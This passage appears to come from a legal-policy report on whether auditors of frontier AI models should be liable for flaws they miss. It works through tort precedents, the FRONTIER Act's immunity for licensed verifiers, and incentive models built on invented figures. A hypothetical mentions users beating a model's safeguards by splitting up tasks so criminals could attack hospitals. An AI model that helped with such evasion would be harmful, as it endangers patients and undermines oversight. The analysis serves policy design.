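Many American courts have since relaxed *Ultramares* by adopting section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an unofficial summary of the law that judges often follow. Under section 552, a professional who carelessly gives false information can be liable for financial loss, but only to the people the professional meant to guide, or knew the client meant to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. The lab's insurer could qualify if the auditor knew the lab would use the report to buy insurance. The hospital couldn't, because it never received the report or based a decision on it.

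Whether someone can sue a certifier depends heavily on the kind of loss they suffered, as the California case *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms* (2021) shows. The plaintiff complained that a certifier had wrongly approved poultry as humanely raised. The law firm Severson & Werson explains that she couldn't use the rule for endorsers of dangerous products because she had suffered no physical injury, and that section 552 limited who could sue over the certificate.

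Section 552 has a broader rule for people with a public duty to provide information, who can be liable to everyone that duty is meant to protect. This rule might cover an auditor that signs a report under the Illinois law. But that law places the duty to have an audit on the lab and concerns only catastrophic risks, so this argument wouldn't help the hospital much after an ordinary cyberattack.

For physical harm, victims can turn to section 324A of the Restatement, which doesn't require them to have read anything. It applies when someone carelessly performs a service for a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people. At least one of three further conditions must also hold:

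- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the person providing the service had taken over a duty that the client owed to the victim;
- the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the service.

The patient could use the lab's neglect to meet the third condition. If the lab's emails showed that it had skipped its own cyber tests because the auditor would do them, she could argue that the lab had relied on the audit and that she was hurt as a result.

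### Testers and endorsers

The American case closest to an AI audit is *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967). In 1963, a fire extinguisher exploded and injured Allen Hempstead while he was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment building where he worked. He sued the manufacturer and UL, the testing company the manufacturer had hired. The extinguisher's label said that UL had inspected it. UL replied that it had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead.

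The federal court in Delaware that heard the case found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability. It predicted that Virginia's courts would follow section 324A, and it refused to dismiss the claim. UL had set safety standards for products that many strangers would use. Its approval had also helped the manufacturer sell the extinguisher, because the county's fire code let officials treat a UL listing as evidence that a product was suitable.

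UL's arrangement with manufacturers resembled an audit of internal controls. Manufacturers tested their own products, and UL visited the factories to check how well the testing worked. UL argued that it didn't approve designs, but the judge called this "straining at words", because UL refused to list any product that failed its standards. An AI auditor that reports favourably on safeguards would have similar trouble claiming that it hadn't approved them.

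*Hempstead* has limits as a precedent. The court only assumed that UL had been careless, and UL could still have won at trial by proving that the manufacturer had assembled the extinguisher badly. To find an increased risk, the judge compared what UL did with what a careful tester would have done. Some later courts have instead asked whether the inspection left people in more danger than they would have been in without it. Under that test, an auditor who merely fails to find a flaw hasn't increased the risk, so the patient would have to rely on one of section 324A's other conditions.

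A California appeal court reached a similar result for endorsements in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969). A woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. She alleged that Hearst, the publisher, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The court held that Hearst had "loaned its reputation" to the shoes for its own profit and therefore owed ordinary care to buyers who relied on the seal. Hearst objected that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court answered that a company claiming superior knowledge can be liable for careless opinions too. This matters for AI auditors because many of their conclusions are expert judgements.

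The court refused to make Hearst liable without fault. Hearst had claimed, at most, to have examined samples, so it couldn't be held responsible for a manufacturing defect in one pair of shoes. An AI auditor could make a similar argument about a model that the lab changed after the audit.

Unlike the buyer in *Hanberry*, who relied on the seal, the hospital patient did not rely on any assurance. But section 311 of the Restatement, which the court applied, also protects third parties whom the speaker should expect to be in danger if someone acts on the false information. The auditor told the lab that its safeguards worked, the lab released the model, and the release endangered people like the patient.

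California's courts have applied *Hanberry* narrowly. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), they rejected a claim against a magazine that had carried an advertisement for a product without endorsing it. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989), they rejected a claim against the club after a criminal shot a guest at a motel listed in its guidebook, because the guidebook contained nothing about security. An auditor that declares the safeguards effective is therefore more exposed to this kind of lawsuit than an outside evaluator that runs some tests and gives no verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6.

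### The surveyor and the sinking ship

British law has given inspectors more protection, at least when the victim loses property. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), a cargo ship called the *Nicholas H* developed cracks during a voyage and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from a classification society, a private body that certifies ships as seaworthy, recommended permanent repairs, but the owners didn't want to unload the ship and put it in dry dock. The surveyor changed his mind and let it sail after temporary repairs. The repairs cracked the next day, and the ship sank a week after it sailed.

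The law capped what the shipowner had to pay, so the cargo owners had recovered only about $500,000 of a $6 million loss. They sued the classification society for the rest. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, assumed the surveyor had been careless and the loss was foreseeable. It still held, with one judge dissenting, that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care (Magrath 1995, *Ship surveyor not liable to cargo owner*).

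The majority in *Marc Rich* thought it unfair to impose a duty on the society. The cargo owners had no contact with it and may not have known about the survey, since they relied on the shipowner to keep the vessel seaworthy. The Court of Appeal had also worried about upsetting the international rules that divide losses between shipowners and cargo owners. Those rules limit the shipowner's liability but would not have limited the society's.

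Lord Lloyd dissented. He thought the surveyor and the cargo were closely connected, because the surveyor knew the cargo would be lost if the ship sank, and his approval practically decided whether the ship sailed. He saw no reason why a contract between the shipowner and the cargo's owners should excuse a careless surveyor who wasn't a party to it.

His objection is stronger in the hospital case. The patient has no contract with the lab, and no international agreement sets out what she can recover from the lab. British courts have also been more willing to find a duty of care when an inspector's carelessness leads to personal injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. An AI auditor could therefore rely on *Marc Rich* if the hospital sued,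 but much less easily if the patient did.

### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

The most extensive litigation against a certifier concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap, unapproved silicone gel. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and the implants' design, so PIP could sell them with Europe's CE safety mark. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. A French government inspection exposed the fraud in March 2010, after PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants worldwide. PIP went into liquidation that month, so the victims needed someone else to sue.

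In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But if there were signs that a device might not meet the legal requirements, the certifier had to take all necessary steps to check. Under the ruling, national law determines when a certifier that failed in this duty must pay victims.

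France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), confirmed that TÜV had breached its duties. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. It had hidden its purchases of the unapproved gel but had not falsified its records for the approved gel. TÜV argued that comparing the two figures would have required a complicated reconciliation of materials, products and stocks, which an auditor needn't attempt without a reason for suspicion. The court upheld the finding that the mismatch was itself an obvious warning sign in records the auditors said they had checked. The mismatch should have led to a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

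The Cour de cassation also upheld the liability of TÜV's French sister company, which had carried out audits as a subcontractor. But it found that the appeal court had contradicted itself by holding both companies responsible for implants made from April 2001. The fraud had begun only in late 2002, and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. A court in Lyon had to reconsider the period and the compensation.

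It took the victims years to win. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that it had met its obligations. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In a parallel case, the court in Aix this time ruled for the victims. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected another 6,205, whose documents didn't prove that they had the model TÜV had certified, according to its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). At €3,000 for each successful claimant, the figure given in DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the provisional payments came to about €40 million, which few AI auditors could pay.

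The first final awards came only in January 2026. The Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women, most of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The women's lawyer expected more such decisions over the next two years.

Two differences from *Marc Rich* help explain the French result. Under French law, people are liable for damage caused by their fault, and the victim doesn't first have to show that they owed him a duty. TÜV also had an official role in a system meant to protect patients, and PIP needed TÜV's certificate to sell the implants in Europe. A voluntary auditor of an American lab has no such role and no power to block sales.

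### Who could sue after the attack on the hospital?

The three victims of the hospital attack would have very different prospects in an American court.

| Victim | Loss | Best claim against the auditor | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Brain damage | Section 324A | Showing that a better audit would have prevented the attack |
| Hospital | Repairs and cancelled operations | Section 324A, if the court treats damaged computers or data as physical harm | Most of the loss is financial |
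| Lab's insurer | Claims paid for the lab | Section 552 | Showing that the auditor knew insurers would rely on the report |

The auditor might argue that it owed the patient no duty because criminals caused her injury. That argument is weak, because the lab had hired the auditor to check whether the model would help criminals. A competent auditor would also know that hospitals are likely targets and that patients can suffer when a hospital's computers fail.

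The patient would then have to prove that the auditor did less than a reasonably competent AI auditor would have done at the time. AI audits have few agreed standards, so each side would probably call experts to say what good practice required. If methods were too immature for anyone to have known how to find a problem, the auditor would not be negligent for missing it. In comments quoted by NTIA, The Future Society opposed making auditors absolutely liable because that would assume novel risks can be audited for. It preferred that developers, deployers and auditors share liability.

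The auditor in the hospital case couldn't easily argue that the weakness was too new to test for, because it had been public for a year. It also couldn't win just by showing that its rivals skipped the test, for the same reason that the tug owner in *The T. J. Hooper* couldn't rely on other owners' lack of radios. It would have a better defense if it had a reason for skipping the test, such as having only three weeks and giving priority to more dangerous flaws, or having good evidence that the lab had already fixed this one. But if the lab's records contained complaints about users who had beaten the safeguards by splitting up tasks, the auditor would be in much the same position as TÜV with the missing gel.

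Causation could be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a competent test had a 90% chance of finding the flaw, and the lab had a 70% chance of fixing it before release once the auditor found it. Even after a fix, the criminals might have used another model, so suppose the attack then had a 75% chance of failing. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is about 47%. On those figures, the auditor's carelessness probably made no difference and the patient should lose, although a jury might consider each step separately and find for her.

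A lab that had ignored earlier warnings would probably have ignored the auditor's too, so the auditor's defence would, perversely, be stronger the more reckless the lab was. PIP couldn't have ignored TÜV's refusal of a certificate so easily, but Illinois doesn't require labs to adopt an auditor's recommendations. The patient could reply that an honest report would have alarmed the lab's insurer and embarrassed the lab when it published the required summary.

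She would also have to show that the criminals used the model the auditor had examined. A lab that updates its models every few weeks and deletes old records could leave her in the same position as the 6,205 women who couldn't identify their implants.

The auditor would be in a stronger position if the lab had given it a narrow task. Suppose the contract covered only the public chatbot, and the criminals used the version that the lab provides to software developers. Section 324A concerns the service that someone undertook to provide, so it wouldn't usually make the auditor liable for a product it never agreed to check. But the report has to match the task. An auditor that tested only the chatbot but wrote that "the lab's safeguards are effective" would have claimed more than it knew. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when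 those no longer hold, which would also make it harder to blame the auditor for harm caused by a later version.

An auditor has a weaker defence if the lab limited its access than if it was hired for a limited task. If the lab refuses to show its records of past misuse, a careful auditor can disclose the refusal, narrow its conclusion or decline to give one. An auditor that passes the safeguards anyway may be negligent. An auditor deceived by the lab has a better excuse, but PIP's fraud didn't protect TÜV from liability. The case would be harder if the auditor's full report disclosed that the lab had withheld records, but the lab's published summary left this out. The insurer might then have a stronger claim against the lab, which misled it, than against the auditor.

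### What the contract can and can't change

Few contracts between labs and auditors are public, but contracts for professional services often contain a disclaimer, a cap on liability and an indemnity. Each would affect the three victims differently.

A disclaimer might say that the report is only for the lab and that nobody else may rely on it. That could defeat the insurer's claim, because the insurer would struggle to justify relying on the report despite the warning. It would do little against the patient, who never agreed to it and whose claim doesn't depend on having read the report. In *Hanberry*, the magazine's seal promised only a refund or a replacement, but the California Court of Appeal held that this promise didn't limit Hearst's liability for an injury. A disclaimer is also less convincing if the auditor lets the lab advertise the result. Some American testing companies in the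 1950s avoided this problem by forbidding clients to use the companies' names in advertisements or to publish reports without permission.

A cap limits what the lab can recover from the auditor, perhaps to the audit fee. With a cap of $500,000, a lab that lost $50 million because of a careless audit could recover only 1% of its loss. The patient could still claim her full $8 million from the auditor, since she never agreed to the cap. If she sued the lab instead, the cap might affect how much the lab could recover from the auditor.

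*Marc Rich* is a partial exception to the principle that a contract affects only the people who made it, because the courts considered the shipping contract when they decided what the classification society owed. But the cargo's owners were parties to that contract and could consider its limits when insuring their cargo, which a hospital patient cannot do.

Under an indemnity, the lab promises to reimburse the auditor for claims by outsiders. This doesn't stop the patient from suing, and it may help her collect if the auditor has little money of its own. But the promise is worthless if the lab is bankrupt, and courts may refuse to enforce it if the auditor acted dishonestly. An indemnity also weakens the auditor's financial reason to be careful, because the lab pays for the auditor's mistakes. If the auditor needs the lab's money to survive a lawsuit, it also has another reason not to upset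 the lab.

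## Should auditors be liable for what they miss?

Auditors of frontier AI should probably face some liability for careless work, capped at an amount they can insure. An auditor that a lab chooses and pays loses little by being lenient if it faces no liability, but the firms best able to pay damages may refuse the work if liability is unlimited. The FRONTIER Act would impose close to no liability. After a catastrophe, a licensed auditor would owe damages only for deaths and serious injuries caused by its own willful misconduct. The bill relies instead on the threat of revoking the auditor's licence.

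Suppose an auditor charges $1 million to examine a model, and there is one chance in 1,000 that it carelessly misses a flaw that then causes $5 billion of harm. Its expected liability is $5 million, five times its fee. A wealthy firm would refuse the job or charge far more. A firm with only $2 million in assets might accept, because it can't lose more than it has and its expected loss is only $2,000. Heavy liability can therefore leave audits to firms that couldn't compensate victims.

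Liability also affects what auditors write. An auditor that fears lawsuits might run only the tests its rivals run and conclude that it "found no evidence" of danger under a long list of conditions. Some of those conditions would honestly describe what the audit covered, but a report with no firm conclusions is of little use to a regulator or an insurer. An auditor that fears only losing its client is tempted instead to understate a serious problem.

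### Gatekeepers and capped liability

Lawyers have debated this trade-off for decades, mostly about accountants. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines liability for private parties who can prevent wrongdoing by withholding their cooperation. An accountant is a gatekeeper if a company can't sell shares to the public without the accountant's signature. Kraakman argued that this kind of liability works under four conditions, and AI auditors meet only some of them:

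- Ordinary penalties can't deter the wrongdoing. This is true of the worst AI catastrophes, since no lab could pay for them.
- The gatekeeper lacks enough private reason to act. AI auditors have reputations to protect, but a lenient one might go for years without exposure.
- The gatekeeper can reliably stop the wrongdoing, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could hire. An AI auditor usually can't, because a lab can ignore its advice or replace it.
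- The law can lead the gatekeeper to detect wrongdoing at a reasonable cost. Nobody knows yet whether this is true of frontier AI, because the methods are so new.

The third condition is the biggest problem. Making an auditor pay for a flaw that it reported and the lab ignored would be unfair and would deter nothing. Liability makes more sense for flaws the auditor failed to find or report.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies, the law professor John Coffee proposed in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004) that auditors and other gatekeepers be liable for a client's fraud even if they had been careful. He thought accountants had become less careful in the 1990s partly because courts and Congress had made them harder to sue, and because consulting for the companies they audited had become more profitable. To keep this liability from bankrupting audit firms,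 he would cap it at a multiple of the highest annual revenue the firm had recently received from that client.

Frank Partnoy, another law professor, replied in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (2004). He also favoured liability without fault, but he would make the gatekeeper pay a percentage of whatever the client owed. The two would set the percentage by contract, subject to a legal minimum.

The two limits differ most after a very large loss. Suppose a lab pays its auditor $3 million a year and then owes victims $1 billion. The auditor would owe at most $30 million under Coffee's limit if the multiple were ten, and $50 million under Partnoy's rule if the percentage were 5%. If the lab owed $20 billion instead, Coffee's limit would still be $30 million, but the auditor would owe $1 billion under Partnoy's rule. Partnoy's rule gives the auditor more reason to concentrate on the worst dangers,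 as long as the auditor or its insurer could pay. Coffee's limit seems better suited to AI auditors, because an insurer could calculate the maximum claim in advance.

Liability without fault is especially attractive in a field with few standards, because a court wouldn't have to decide what a competent AI auditor would have done. Auditors would gain nothing by compiling records to prove that they had followed the usual procedure, so they would spend money on whatever found the most flaws. But they would also have to pay for harm from flaws that no one could have found, and they would pass that cost on to labs through higher fees without making audits any better.

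### What the FRONTIER Act would bar

Neither Coffee nor Partnoy wanted to abolish gatekeepers' liability, but section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act would nearly do that for IVOs, the private auditors that the bill would license. An IVO that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune, under federal and state law, from "all claims for loss" that result if a catastrophic risk of that model becomes reality.

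The only exception to the immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. It doesn't cover property losses, so a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if it proved that the IVO deliberately hid the danger. The immunity also seems to cover claims by the lab that hired the IVO.

The exception is narrower than it sounds. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which protects makers of vaccines and other products used in health emergencies. The wrongdoer must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that made the harm highly likely to outweigh the benefit. The act states that this standard is harder to meet than recklessness. Suppose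 an IVO strongly suspects that a lab has faked its test results, but approves the lab's precautions without checking because the report is due. That might well be reckless, but it probably wouldn't be willful misconduct.

Victims would also have trouble proving their case. They would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". They couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the court had considered any request to dismiss the case. Until then, they would have to rely largely on redacted public reports, because the bill exempts the versions sent to the government from freedom of information requests. An IVO that had followed the bill's requirements and all official guidance could not lose such a case.

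The 2005 law also provides for a fund to compensate people seriously injured by the products it covers, but the FRONTIER Act creates no such fund. Victims could still sue the lab, which gets no immunity under the bill, though they might get nothing if the lab is insolvent.

The immunity applies only to catastrophes, so the patient in the earlier hospital example could still sue an IVO for ordinary negligence. But if criminals used the same flaw to shut down 100 hospitals in one attack and 60 patients suffered brain damage, the harm would exceed the bill's threshold of 50, and none of the 60 could sue the IVO for that same negligence.

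It is also unclear when a catastrophic risk has materialised. Suppose an attack could easily have killed thousands, but people contained it after 30 deaths. An IVO might claim immunity by arguing that the catastrophic risk had materialised, and the victims' families would have to argue that the event was not a catastrophe.

The bill counts only foreseeable dangers as catastrophic risks, but this does little to help victims. The IVO is immune if it could have foreseen the danger. The immunity may not apply to a danger nobody could have foreseen, but a negligence claim would probably fail anyway.

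### Who would remain exposed

Compliance auditors, who check each year whether a lab has followed its own safety framework, don't get this immunity. They need no federal licence and would face ordinary claims after a catastrophe. A very large lab would need both kinds of audit, so after the same disaster, victims could sue the compliance auditor, but not the IVO, for carelessness. This is hard to justify, because the IVO has the more important job of judging whether the lab's precautions are adequate.

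The difference could also distort the market. If a licensed IVO did both audits for a lab, its immunity might cover both, because the clause protects it against claims for catastrophic loss from any model it has assessed. Unlicensed auditors would then have to charge more to cover their risk, or leave compliance audits of the largest labs to the IVOs.

Subcontractors' liability is also unclear. An IVO may hire a specialist, for example to test whether a model can help make biological weapons. Under the bill, the specialist would "stand in the place of" the IVO and have the same duties, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs. It also doesn't mention the IVO's employees, including the senior person who signs the report. If courts read the clause literally, victims might sue the specialist or the signatory instead, and both may have less money than the IVO.

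State law couldn't fill most of these gaps. Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning audits, safety disclosures and incident reports. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence claims against labs should survive. But that exception applies only to section 9, so it wouldn't restore the claims against IVOs that section 5's immunity bars. California's AB 1405 might fall outside section 9 because it regulates auditors rather than developers, but California couldn't use it to make IVOs pay for catastrophes.

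### How the bill changed over the summer

The immunity came from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Its wording was nearly identical, but the rules around it differed.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks that a lab follows its framework | An IVO, with immunity | An independent auditor, with no immunity of its own |
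| What happens to an IVO if a model it verified proves inadequate | It loses its licence | It loses its licence unless it reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and the lab failed to act |
| What victims must set out when they sue for willful misconduct | Detailed facts supporting each part of the claim | No special requirement |
| Common-law claims, such as negligence | The section on state laws expressly leaves them alone | Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws but doesn't mention the common law |
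| When the immunity ends | After three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date |

Parts of the June draft seem to have come straight from the vaccine law. The draft required victims to describe misconduct relating to "the covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person, which makes no sense for an AI model. The July bill dropped that whole requirement, which slightly helps victims.

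Losing the end date mattered more. Immunity is easiest to defend as a temporary way to attract auditors to a new field, and a three-year limit would have forced Congress to reconsider it once insurers had some experience of the risk. But three years might have been too short to reassure auditors, since the draft didn't say whether an IVO could be sued over earlier assessments once the immunity expired.

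It isn't clear whether the July version will become law. In September, Obernolte hoped that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November, and he thought the bill could join a package eligible for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won control of the House and will take over the committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was still unclear what the new majorities would do about AI. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trahan, a Democrat, was one of its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*)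 and could do so.

### Losing a licence instead of paying damages

The bill's main sanction against a careless IVO is the loss of its licence. The Under Secretary must write rules that require revocation in several situations, including when an IVO loses its independence from the AI industry or its methods become obsolete. Most importantly, the rules must require revocation when a model the IVO verified turns out to lack adequate precautions against catastrophic risk.

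To keep its licence in that case, the IVO must prove that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate fixes. It must also prove that the failure happened because the lab didn't carry out those fixes, not because the IVO's own work was deficient. The June draft had no such defence, so an IVO could have lost its licence over a danger it had reported and the lab had ignored.

Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill partly because the government could revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field". It wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Revocation has two advantages over damages. It doesn't require an accident, so the government could remove a bad IVO before anyone was hurt. It can also cost a small IVO more than a lawsuit could, because the IVO's future business may be worth more than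 its present assets.

Suppose an IVO has $5 million in assets and expects its licence to bring in $10 million of future profit. Spending another $400,000 on a more thorough assessment would reduce its chance of missing a dangerous flaw by five percentage points. Losing the licence would cost it $10 million, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if at least 80% of missed flaws lead to revocation. A ruinous court judgment would take its assets as well, for a total loss of $15 million, so the threshold would fall to 53% if missed flaws led to such judgments instead.

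Damages are the harsher sanction in this example, but probably the less likely one, because a missed flaw must cause harm and a victim must then win in court. Many missed flaws would never cause harm. Revocation only requires the Under Secretary to find that the lab's precautions were inadequate. Which threat works better therefore depends on how willing the Under Secretary is to order revocation, and there are several reasons to expect hesitation.

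One reason is that revoking a licence would embarrass the office that granted it. The Under Secretary must find every part of the IVO's plan adequate before granting a licence. If the office later revokes the licence over an inadequate model, it may have to admit that it approved a bad plan.

Another is that there may be few other IVOs, so closing one could leave some labs without their six-monthly assessments. Accounting has had the same problem. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after a criminal conviction, leaving four large international firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save Andersen. Officials who remember this may be reluctant to close an IVO over one mistake, and the bill gives them no smaller penalty to impose. It forbids IVOs from knowingly misleading the government but sets fines only for labs. A separate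 law against lying to the government might still apply.

The rule would be too harsh on some IVOs, because one that used the best available methods could lose its licence for missing something no one knew how to find. It would also be too lenient on some individuals. If an IVO closed, the staff who did the careless work could move to another one and might lose little.

The defence for reported problems also gives IVOs a reason to list even minor ones. An IVO that recommends five important fixes could lose its licence over a sixth problem that it left out because it thought it minor. If it recommends 150 fixes, it is much less likely to have left anything out, but the lab and the government would then have to work out which ones matter. The bill requires the IVO to recommend adequate fixes but doesn't penalise it for recommending too many.

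Victims also get nothing from revocation. With $5 million in assets, the IVO in the example could have covered only 0.5% of a $1 billion loss, so immunity would take little from them. Immunity would take more from them if the IVO carried liability insurance, which the bill doesn't require. An insurer with $100 million at stake would have a reason to check the IVO's methods, and it might raise the IVO's premium after a poor assessment, before any catastrophe. Immunity largely removes the insurer's reason to pay attention to the worst risks.

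### Protection that an auditor has to earn

Under the bill, an IVO's immunity depends only on whether it had a licence at the time, regardless of how well it did a particular assessment. It keeps that immunity even if the licence is later revoked. Brundage and colleagues instead propose conditional safe harbours, which protect an auditor only if it meets certain requirements.

For example, the law might bar lawsuits over missed flaws if the auditor disclosed its conflicts of interest, recorded what it tested, stated every limit on its access and promptly reported serious dangers to the regulator. An auditor that hid a limit on its access would face ordinary negligence claims. The IVO that suspected faked test results would probably lose its protection because it failed to report them. Small, honest auditors could still afford to enter the market, which is the main benefit of immunity.

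As with shields for labs, an auditor that earns protection by following a list of procedures may do little else. Vague conditions, such as "good faith" or "reasonable skill", are harder to satisfy mechanically, but a court would have to decide whether the auditor had met them, so the auditor would pay for lawyers even if it won. A combination would probably work better than either extreme. An auditor would have capped, insured liability for carelessness, but the cap would not apply if it was reckless or dishonest. Congress could set the cap low at first and raise it as insurers learned more.

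### Rewarding vigilance

Governments could also pay auditors for doing well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this using Hadfield and Clark's idea of regulatory markets. In the model, AI companies compete to develop technology first and can go faster by neglecting safety. Private regulators, who act as auditors, decide how much to invest in detecting such neglect. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so participants gradually copy strategies that have worked well for others rather than calculating the best one.

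The paper compares two ways for a government to reward the regulators. "Bounty Incentives" pay them only for catching unsafe behaviour. "Vigilant Incentives" pay them unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Bounties can fail because companies learn how thorough their regulators are. If companies behave safely whenever they face a thorough regulator, that regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty.

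A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. The government offers a reward of $1 million. A thorough auditor spends $400,000 more than a superficial one, and every lab it audits behaves safely. Labs with a superficial auditor neglect safety, and the auditor catches one in five of them.

| Government's rule | Average gain for a thorough auditor | Average gain for a superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|
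| Pay only for catching an unsafe lab | –$400,000 | $200,000 |
| Pay unless the auditor missed an unsafe lab | $600,000 | $200,000 |

The bounty gives auditors a reason to become superficial, which then gives labs a reason to become unsafe. The paper recommends the second rule, Vigilant Incentives, because it rewards thorough auditors for keeping labs safe. The paper also warns that governments could easily choose rewards that discourage better auditing.

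This result about incentives comes from a model, not from evidence about real auditors. It assumes that labs know how thorough their auditors are and that the government learns what the auditors missed. If the government discovered only 30% of misses in the example, the superficial auditor would gain $760,000 on average, more than the thorough one. The thorough auditor gains more only if the government discovers more than half of the misses. That condition is hard to meet for catastrophic risks, which may stay hidden for years.

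The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule is similar to the model in Vigilant Incentives, since an IVO keeps its licence unless an AI model it verified proves inadequate. The July defence brings the two closer, because an IVO no longer loses its licence if it detected the danger and the lab ignored its advice. But in the paper's model a regulator is penalised for missing what it should have found, while an IVO could lose its licence over a flaw that no existing test could detect. Labs would also still pay the IVOs, so an IVO could gain from leniency, and a government reward would have to be large to offset that gain.

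The random repeat assessments and planted flaws suggested earlier would reveal more of what auditors miss without waiting for accidents. Planted flaws would also help show whether an IVO was careless or missed something no competent auditor could have found, because the government would choose flaws that existing methods can detect.

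## How should the loss be divided when lab and auditor both failed?

When a lab and its auditor were both careless, the lab should usually owe victims the whole loss and then recover what it can from the auditor. The lab decides whether to release the model, and usually only the lab could pay for a large accident. The auditor should still owe a smaller, insured amount, so that careless work costs it something. But if the harm far exceeds what the lab owns, dividing the loss differently does little for victims, and whether the lab is insured matters more.

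### One loss under four rules

Suppose a model causes $2 billion of harm. A court finds the lab 75% at fault for releasing the model with poor safeguards and the auditor 25% at fault for missing the problem. The lab therefore owes $1.5 billion and the auditor owes $500 million. The lab can pay any amount, but the auditor can pay only $50 million, including its insurance.

| Rule | Lab pays ($m) | Auditor pays ($m) | Victims collect ($m) |
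|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 1,500 | 50 | 1,550 |
| Joint and several liability | 1,950 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Auditor immune, its share deducted | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Auditor immune, nothing deducted | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the lab can seek the auditor's $500 million share through a claim for contribution after paying the victims. But the auditor has only $50 million, so the lab bears the other $450 million. Under several liability, the victims would bear that loss instead.

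Several liability also rewards a lab for hiring a careless auditor with little money. Without an auditor, the lab would have been the only wrongdoer and would have owed $2,000 million. The auditor's mistake reduces what the lab owes by $500 million, but victims can collect only $50 million of that from the auditor.

This discount would weaken the lab's own safety work, as a legal shield would. In the earlier model, the lab expected to pay 30% of any harm, and an ordinary audit reduced the chance of an accident from 16.7% to 12.5%. If courts always assigned a quarter of the blame for a missed flaw to the auditor, the lab would expect to pay only 22.5% of the harm, and the chance of an accident would rise to 15.4%. If they assigned half, the chance of an accident would rise to 20%, which is higher than with no audit. Joint and several liability removes most of the discount and gives the lab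 a reason to choose an auditor with good insurance.

The contract between the lab and the auditor can change who finally pays. If it caps the lab's claims against the auditor at $500,000, and the cap covers claims for contribution, the lab bears all but $500,000 of a $2 billion loss. If the lab has promised to indemnify the auditor, the lab bears the whole loss. Under joint and several liability, victims still collect everything as long as the lab is solvent.

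### Whether the auditor's immunity also protects the lab

The FRONTIER Act would make licensed auditors immune from nearly all claims after a catastrophe. In the example, immunity saves the auditor $50 million, but the lab saves $500 million at the victims' expense if the court deducts the auditor's share from what the lab owes. If the court deducts nothing, the lab pays $50 million more than it would if the auditor weren't immune, because it can't recover anything from the auditor.

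American states differ on whether a defendant can deduct the share of a party that is immune from suit, and California's courts have ruled both ways. Since 1986, each defendant in California has owed only its own share of compensation for pain and other non-financial harm, while defendants remain jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a farm worker injured by a machine couldn't sue his employer because it was immune, but the state's supreme court let the manufacturer deduct the employer's share of the non-financial harm. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the same court refused to let an asbestos company deduct a share for tobacco companies, because the law at the time protected them so completely that, legally, they had done nothing wrong.

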